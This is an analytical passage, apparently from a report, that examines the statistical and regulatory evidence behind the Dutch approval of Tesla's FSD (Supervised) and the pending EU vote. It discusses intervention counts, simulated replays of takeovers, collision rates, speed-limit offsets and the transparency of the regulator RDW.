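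Failures were concentrated in a few categories. The car failed 846 of 34,024 tests at traffic lights, or one in 40, and these made up more than a third of all failures. It failed one in 14 tests at stop signs, about one in 14 that required it to keep out of a bus lane, and one in 17 at highway exits. The daytime results are divided into six sets, apparently one for each city. The car failed 26 of 113 highway exit tests in one set and none in the other five.

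Tesla's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat each test as independent, even though the drivers repeated the same routes between 32 and 184 times. A car that misreads a particular stop sign once will probably misread it again, so a hundred visits to that sign provide much less information than one visit to each of a hundred signs. The software also changed during testing, and customers now have later versions.

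### Comfort or danger?

Tesla reports that none of the tests led to a "safety-critical event". A trained driver was ready to intervene in every test, so this result is better evidence of how safe the driver and car are together than of how safe the car is alone. The seriousness of the 2,267 failures depends on what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, which could range from a few minutes' delay after a missed highway exit to a death after running a red light.

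Customers' reasons for taking over vary even more. They may want to park or overtake a slow lorry, or the car may hesitate too long at a roundabout. A raw count combines these takeovers with the rare ones that prevent a crash.

A manufacturer can begin to sort interventions using data from the seconds before each one: the time to collision, the braking required, whether the car was about to cross a solid line or a red light, and how abruptly the driver reacted. The driver's reaction is not enough by itself, because a nervous driver may brake hard when there is no danger and a skilled one may correct a dangerous error gently.

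Replaying the takeover in a simulator is a more direct method. Engineers reconstruct the scene from the car's recordings, remove the driver's action and let the driving software continue. They then check whether it would have recovered, broken a rule or hit something. The result depends on how other road users would have reacted. For example, a pedestrian who stepped back when the car stopped might have kept walking or jumped clear if it hadn't. Engineers should therefore run each scene many times with different assumptions about those reactions.

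*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports results from this method for 6.1 million miles in and around Phoenix, nearly all driven with a trained operator at the wheel. Waymo's cars had 18 actual contacts with vehicles, people or objects, and simulation predicted 29 more if the operators had not taken over. A report that listed only actual contacts would therefore have left out most of those expected without operator intervention.

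Replay is harder for an end-to-end model. Once the simulated car leaves the real car's path, the recorded camera images no longer match its view, so the simulator has to generate new ones. If these are unrealistic, the model may behave differently than it would on the road.

Engineers should also count a replayed red-light violation as a hazard even if the replay shows no collision, because otherwise the result depends on whether anyone happened to be crossing.

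Outsiders can't do this for FSD because Tesla keeps the recordings private, which is not unusual. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 employees of autonomous-vehicle companies about why companies don't share such data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and crash and near-crash data can reveal how a company improves its models. A regulator could address this concern by asking for the number of takeovers in each severity class and checking a random sample of the replays, without publishing any recordings.

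### Why a falling count is ambiguous

In the terms of the combined failure-rate model, the automation fails f times per mile and the driver misses a fraction u of these failures. If drivers also take over n times per mile when nothing dangerous is happening, the number of interventions per mile is:

I = f × (1 − u) + n

Interventions can therefore fall because f has fallen, which is good, or because u has risen, which is bad. They can also fall because n has fallen, which may mean only that drivers have relaxed.

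Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors in 100,000 miles. New owners miss one in 100 of these errors and also take control 100 times for comfort, so they intervene about 110 times. A year later, the software is the same, but the owners trust it more. Over the same distance, they take control for comfort only 40 times and miss one dangerous error in five. Interventions have fallen to 48, which looks like a 56% improvement, but uncorrected errors have risen twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2.

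In its European file, Tesla says that collision and disengagement rates have both fallen, and takes this to mean that FSD is "becoming safer even as drivers rely on it more". Looking at both rates together is sensible, since inattentive drivers should cause more collisions. But Tesla cites its fourth study for the disengagement rates, and that study contains only the fatigue data.

The collision trend also varies by road type. Between 2024 and 2025, major collisions per mile with FSD fell by roughly 40% on each of the three non-highway road types, although only the fall on urban collectors was statistically significant. On highways, the rate rose by 17%, which could be chance. If drivers also intervened less on highways, Tesla's data could not show whether the software had improved or drivers were watching less closely.

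Tesla could separate these explanations by counting the car's errors independently of driver interventions. It could run a later, better model over old recordings to find moments when the car was about to make a mistake, and have people check a sample. It could then calculate what share of those mistakes drivers corrected and how much time they had left when they did. If interventions fall while that share holds steady, the software has probably improved. If the share drops or drivers react later, they are watching less closely, regardless of how the number of interventions has changed.

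### Minor accidents on video

Drivers' own videos are another source of near misses. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, searched YouTube, Twitter and three Chinese video sites for "micro accidents", abnormal but not fatal events such as weaving or sudden braking. They describe the cars as Level 3, but the drivers in the videos had to monitor the system, which makes it Level 2.

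The final set contained 277 clips. In 118, the car made a risky lane change or took the wrong route at a fork. In 85, it failed to keep steadily to its lane, in 55 it braked in an emergency, and in 19 it broke a traffic rule. Four fifths of the events were not classed as emergency braking, so a manufacturer that tracked only hard braking would probably miss many of them. The cars often sounded a warning when they weaved but generally gave none for bad lane changes or traffic violations, so drivers had to notice those themselves.

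Xiang and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the events. They showed online participants with driving licences 40 of the clips, each cut off 0.4 seconds before the event. Participants predicted an event in only 61 of 189 responses. Their ratings of risk depended much more on how bad an accident would be than on how likely it seemed, so they may have overlooked small errors with mild consequences.

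According to the paper, two thirds of "drivers" failed to recognise the risk, but these people were watching a half-minute clip on a screen. They couldn't feel the car move and had no experience of how it usually drove. Every clip also led up to an event. Without clips of uneventful driving, some of the 61 correct answers could have come from people who would have predicted an accident in any video.

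The clips can't provide a rate either, because nobody knows how many miles the uploaders drove. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer to upload videos in which the car is at fault. Engineers can still use the clips to learn which errors to look for.

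## The Dutch approval of FSD (Supervised) and the pending EU decision

Nobody outside Tesla can check most of its safety data unless a regulator demands to see them. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the authorities investigate afterwards. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains that an authority in the European Union has to approve a car or a new feature in advance. RDW approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026 after testing it for more than 18 months. The approval applied only in the Netherlands at first, and EU member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on extending it to the whole Union.

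### UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. A United Nations body adopted it in March 2024. According to Živě.cz's *Autonomní Tesly budou příští rok jezdit i v Evropě* (2024), the car has to check that the driver is watching the road and holding the wheel, and warn the driver in stages. For example, after about five seconds without hands on the wheel, it must display a message telling the driver to put them back, then add a sound or vibration if the driver doesn't comply. If the driver keeps relying on the system too much, the car can disable it for later trips. Manufacturers must also collect data on the system in use and report to the approval authority once a year.

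The regulation also restricts hands-off driving to motorways. According to a summary of a paper by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 forbids a preset that makes the car exceed the speed limit it has detected (SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD): UE verso l'ok* (2026)). The revised regulation, the "02 series", will apply in the EU from January 2027. ETSC says that Mercedes-Benz designed its MB.Drive Assist Pro for this version and needs no exemption.

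FSD (Supervised) needs an exemption because it departs from the rules in ways described by Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads as well as motorways, and the car can adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when the speed limit is uncertain. Tesla also needed some exemptions because the rules were written for separate systems working in parallel, whereas FSD uses a single end-to-end model for all functions.

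Traficom describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as the system's "primary means of risk management". The European approval therefore depends heavily on the driver, so evidence about the model alone can't justify it.

### The Article 39 exemption

Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 allows new technology onto the market even if it conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. One country's authority assesses the evidence and may grant a provisional approval, valid only in that country. It then asks the European Commission to authorise the approval for the whole EU, and the member states vote on this in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles.

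Other countries may recognise the provisional approval before the vote. Eleven had done so by early December 2026, but they did not all repeat the Dutch tests. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that other regulators rely heavily on RDW's research. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) reports that, four days after the Dutch decision, Tesla lobbied Swedish authorities to approve FSD before they had reviewed any documentation. The twelve national approvals, including the Dutch one, are therefore much weaker evidence than twelve independent assessments would be.

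The legal test also implies that a new system should be compared with assistance systems that follow Regulation 171. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers have ten collisions over some distance when driving manually, five with a system that follows the regulation, and six with a new system. The new system is safer than manual driving but less safe than what the rules already allow, so it should fail. Tesla's publicity relies on a comparison with manual driving, which isn't enough to show that a system passes the test.

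Ford's BlueCruise also has an Article 39 approval, but only for certain motorways. FSD drives in towns and on country roads too, so Ford's approval is little evidence of whether drivers can supervise FSD on those roads.

### What RDW says it did

In June, after questions in the Dutch parliament, RDW published its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW compared data from test cars with FSD, which had driven 1.8 million km in Europe, with baseline data from the most recent Tesla models without FSD. It also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Testing took more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, and included busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

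This baseline is better than the US average that Tesla advertises, because it compares new cars with new cars. But RDW does not say who drove the cars, on which roads, or whether those without FSD were using another assistance system, as the comparison in Article 39 requires.

The most important detail is who drove in each group. If RDW compared trained drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving manually, as Tesla did for its European braking figures, the result shows how safe FSD is with a professional supervisor. RDW may have corrected for this, but it hasn't said so.

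Most of the distance must also have come from Tesla's driving, because covering 1.8 million km in 3,000 hours would require averaging 600 km/h. RDW's audit of Tesla's data is therefore at least as important as the tests RDW ran itself.

The Reuters investigation raises doubts about how freely RDW could work. UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands* summarises the emails. Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill for five months of work, and a week later an RDW employee invited the company to suggest how to reduce the effort. Tesla wanted to submit its own test reports instead of having an inspector present, and RDW proposed watching some tests remotely. Tesla also demanded advance notice of specific tests, and RDW agreed.

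Advance notice of a test matters more for a learned model than for a conventional part, because a manufacturer that knows the test can train the model on similar scenes, and the model may then pass without being any better in other scenes. Nothing in the published emails shows that Tesla did this. Playtech's *Tesla a făcut presiuni asupra autorităților europene pentru aprobarea conducerii automate* (2026) rightly notes that the emails prove neither that FSD is unsafe nor that the approval was unlawful. RDW says that contact with manufacturers is routine and did not compromise its independence.

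### What 1.8 million kilometres can show

Collision statistics can't have contributed much to the approval. RDW publishes no collision rates, so this estimate uses Tesla's North American figures, although roads, drivers and software differ. Manually driven Teslas there have one major collision every 2.03 million miles, or 3.27 million km. At that rate, manual driving over 1.8 million km would result in an average of 0.55 major collisions, and the chance of having none would be exp(−0.55), or 58%.

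If FSD's major collision rate were a third of the manual rate, as Tesla reports for North America, the test cars would have an 83% chance of having no major collisions. A record with none would therefore barely help to distinguish a system three times as safe as manual driving from one that is only equally safe. Nor would it rule out a dangerous system, because by the rule of three the 95% upper bound would be one major collision per 600,000 km, more than five times the manual rate. To show that the rate is no higher than in manual driving, the test cars would need to cover about 9.8 million km without a major collision.

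RDW's own tests can support other claims, such as that the car warns a driver who looks away for too long. Engineers can check this in a few runs because the car should do it every time. Rare errors are much harder to find this way. If RDW had spread 1,000 runs evenly over 50 situations and the car had passed all 20 runs of one situation, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that situation would still be 14%.

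### "Without any relevant incidents"

RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with FSD in the Netherlands since the approval, without any relevant incidents. At the North American rate for manual driving, cars would have about seven major collisions over that distance, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a thousand. If "relevant incident" meant a major collision, this would be strong evidence that the collision rate with FSD was lower than that manual rate.

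RDW does not define the term, however. EVwire regards RDW's figures as support for Tesla's, but notes that Tesla itself had reported three collisions in 7 million km of Dutch driving off the highway. The term therefore probably excludes some collisions, and may cover only those that RDW attributes to the system. That would be a poor measure for a supervised car, because when the model errs and the driver fails to correct it, the driver is legally responsible and the collision may be recorded as human error.

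The record would also be surprisingly good if the term did cover every major collision. At Tesla's North American rate with FSD, 24 million km would produce about 2.5 major collisions on average, and the chance of having none would be only 8%.

For now, RDW requires monthly reports instead of annual ones. These let it examine individual incidents quickly, but detecting a bad software update from collision counts would still take months. The Dutch fleet drove roughly 11 million km a month, which would result in about one major collision a month at the North American FSD rate. If an update doubled that rate, RDW would need about eight months of data for an 80% chance of detecting the change. By September, owners in five countries were driving about 30 million km a month, and with all of their data RDW would need about three months.

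It is unclear whether anyone combines the data in this way. ETSC reports that a Swiss representative asked on 1 July whether RDW would do the monitoring analysis for countries that adopt the approval. RDW answered that if a situation arose in such a country, it would contact that country's authorities. This may work for a single serious crash, but a small rise in collisions spread over twelve countries would not stand out in any of them.

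### Tesla's claim of 4.1 times fewer crashes

On 1 September, Tesla announced that FSD was 4.1 times less likely to crash than manual driving, based on 100 million km in the Netherlands, Denmark, Belgium, Estonia and Lithuania. More than 70,000 customers were using FSD, according to *Tesla FSD ha ridotto di 5,2 volte gli incidenti in Europa* (2026). The figure of 4.1 is imprecise because it is based on only 12 collisions, although chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

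Tesla had claimed a ratio of 5.2 in July. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) gives the underlying figures as no major collisions in 41.9 million km on highways and six collisions in 23.8 million km on other roads. If both announcements count collisions in the same way, customers had six collisions in about the first 65 million km and another six in the next 35 million. The rate nearly doubled, but even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, at least six of the 12 collisions would fall in the later period about one time in five. The decline from 5.2 to 4.1 is therefore not good evidence that FSD became less safe.

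The July figures by road type are more informative. Tesla claimed a 2.8-fold advantage for FSD off the highway, where it had six collisions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 7.6. Tesla claimed an 8.5-fold advantage on highways, but FSD had no collisions there and the ratio can't be calculated with zero, so Tesla must have substituted another number. If it counted zero as one, manual driving would have produced 8.5 collisions on highways and about 17 elsewhere, or 25 in total. Dividing by the six that occurred gives an overall ratio of 4.2, not 5.2. Road mix could explain the gap, since 64% of the distance with FSD was on highways.

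Customers also had little experience with the system. The 70,000 customers drove 100 million km with it, an average of only about 1,400 km each, and Tesla was offering free trials of up to two months. In one of the earlier studies of Level 2 drivers, attention had dropped significantly after six to eight weeks, and many of Tesla's customers may not have used the system for that long. Their driving also ran only from April to August, so it included no winter months. If the manual figures cover a whole year, the difference in season favours FSD.

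Tesla also presents FSD as a way to save lives. Even at the US death rate, which is higher than in much of western Europe, about 0.7 deaths would be expected in 100 million km of driving, so a fleet no safer than average would often have none over that distance. Claims Journal reports that all seven researchers who examined Tesla's European study for Reuters said it provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. They also said that honking and indicator use, two of the study's proxies, are poor measures of crash danger.

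### ETSC's questions

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions. The table lists the main ones alongside what RDW has said in its two public statements.

| ETSC asked | RDW has said publicly |
|---|---|
| What evidence shows a benefit beyond automatic braking and lane keeping, which EU law already requires? | Correct use of the system makes a positive contribution to road safety. No results published. |
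| How does the monitoring judge whether hands are free, and does it notice a phone? | Sensors check the driver's eyes and whether the hands are available. No error rates published. |
| How does hands-off driving affect reaction times? | Nothing. |
| Did RDW test the system at night and in other EU countries? | Tests covered many road types and extreme weather. Night and other countries not mentioned. |
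| How did RDW deal with the US investigations? | The US and European versions are not comparable. |
| How did RDW assess overreliance after days, weeks or months of use? | The car monitors drivers strictly and can lock them out. No long-term results published. |

Ford's monitoring has already rated a driver attentive while she was apparently holding a phone above the wheel. RDW says that reading a newspaper is not possible with FSD on, but a phone would be a harder test because it is smaller and closer to the line of sight. The public would learn much more from the error rate for phones.

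RDW's answer about the US investigations is reasonable, because Tesla does sell different software in Europe. But the same reasoning also applies to evidence in Tesla's favour. Most of the collision data in Tesla's European file come from North America, so they can't support the approval if the North American and European versions aren't comparable.

In a June letter to transport ministers, ETSC argued that RDW's claim of a positive contribution holds only if FSD adds something to the safety equipment that cars already have and creates no new risks. A collision rate for the driver and automation together would cover both conditions if the comparison cars had the same equipment, but benefits and new risks could partly cancel out in that rate. For example, FSD might prevent many rear-end crashes and cause a few at red lights, and regulators might reasonably want to know about both even if the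 total fell.

### Speed limits and taking the wheel

The most concrete objection from governments was that drivers could set FSD to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. TechCentral.ie reports that Sweden's Transport Administration, in a letter obtained by Reuters, said the EU should not approve FSD unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. Clubic's *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* reports that France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused to accept the system in July for the same reason, and because it did too little to keep drivers vigilant at junctions and roundabouts.

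According to Traficom, Tesla justified the offset by saying that the car sometimes misreads the limit and would then drive too slowly, and that a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when other drivers don't. Both problems are real, but a 50% offset also lets a driver speed deliberately, and Traficom noted that speeding is very common in Finland.

A few kilometres per hour make a large difference in a 30 km/h zone. A driver travelling at 30 km/h who takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops within 12.7 metres. With the same reaction time and braking, a car that started at 33 km/h is still moving at about 19 km/h after 12.7 metres, and one that started at 45 km/h has barely begun to slow.

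In October, Germany promised to support Tesla in exchange for a cap on the offset and a new name for the system in Europe. Since 3 November, Tesla has limited the offset to 10%, and the offset now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. According to SicurAUTO.it, ETSC considers that any offset still breaks Regulation 171, because the driver can set the car to exceed the speed limit for a whole trip.

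The cap also doesn't prevent speeding when the car misreads a sign. If the car mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h road, a 10% offset allows 55 km/h. In July, the Belgian road-safety organisation Johanna.be tested FSD in 30 km/h zones in Brussels. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, at an average of 44 km/h, and often displayed the wrong limit. The sample is small and comes from one city, and later software may do better, but a regulator could repeat the test cheaply after every update.

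Traficom was also concerned that in hands-off driving, a driver who needs to correct the steering must first reach for the wheel, which may be turning, while still watching the traffic. At 100 km/h, the car travels 14 metres for every half second this takes. Another concern was overtaking on winding two-lane roads, where Tesla's own manual says the system works less well. Traficom's overall view was nevertheless positive. It said FSD often makes safer decisions than a human driver, and Finland has since recognised the Dutch approval.

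On 16 November, RDW approved an update that warns drivers earlier if they lose concentration during a manoeuvre and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. The earlier warning seems to address France's concern about junctions. On 4 December, Tabarot announced that France would vote in favour, citing guarantees from Tesla and road tests by his ministry's technical services. However, Lautier points out in *Tesla FSD : feu vert de la France avant le vote européen* that Tabarot disclosed neither the test protocol nor the changes France had requested. France also asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and prompt assessment of drivers' feedback, according to Ta Nea's *Tesla* (2026).

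These changes probably make the system safer, but Tesla collected its European collision data with an earlier version. Tesla would have to measure whether the new warnings make drivers look up sooner or merely annoy them. A single European collision rate would also combine two ways of supervising the car. Italy recognised the approval on 19 November but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, while Dutch drivers may take them off.

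### The vote possible on 15 December

The committee discussed FSD in June and October without voting. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the Commission postponed the committee's next meeting from 1 December to 15 December. The draft agenda lists the Dutch request "with possible vote", so the committee could put off the decision again.

EU approval requires support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Together with France and Germany, the Netherlands and the eleven countries that have recognised its approval would make up 14 states and 62.4% of the population, according to a count cited by Clubic. One more country with at least 2.6% of the population would then be enough. Spain is large enough, but it had not announced its position.

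This count assumes that every country which has recognised the approval will vote for it. ETSC points out that they don't have to, and Traficom has said the same publicly. If Finland abstained, for example, Tesla would need two more countries. However, ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected, and says the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority.

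If the committee rejects the request, Article 39 requires RDW to withdraw its approval within six months, and the national approvals based on it would lapse too. Tesla would then have to switch FSD off for customers who already use it, or change it to comply with Regulation 171.

If the committee approves the request, Tesla may offer FSD throughout the EU. Under Article 40, the Commission would also have to adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the adapted rules. The vote therefore also affects other manufacturers' cars, whose driver monitoring may be better or worse than Tesla's.

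### Which parts of the safety case are public

RDW has published several versions of its conclusion. In April, it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it called FSD "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test. It also says that the correct use of FSD contributes to road safety. The first two claims require a comparison with other assistance systems, and the third requires a comparison with manual driving. RDW has described only one set of comparison cars and has not explained how their data support all three claims.

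The word "correct" also makes the third claim much weaker. A driver who always watches the road and corrects every error in time is using the system correctly, and almost any assistance would look safe with such a driver. A safety case also has to cover drivers who look at their phones.

The public also knows roughly how much testing RDW did, but not how FSD performed. RDW has not published its pass criteria, the number of runs that FSD failed, the collision rates it compared or the error rate of the driver monitoring. Electrek reports that RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively". RDW may well have a sound argument linking the tests to its conclusion, but outsiders can't tell without the results.

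RDW cites Tesla's trade secrets as its reason for withholding the test data. That is a good reason not to release camera recordings or details of the model, which competitors could use, but a much weaker reason to withhold the definition of a "relevant incident" or monthly collision counts by severity and country, with the distance driven, because publishing those would not reveal how the software works.
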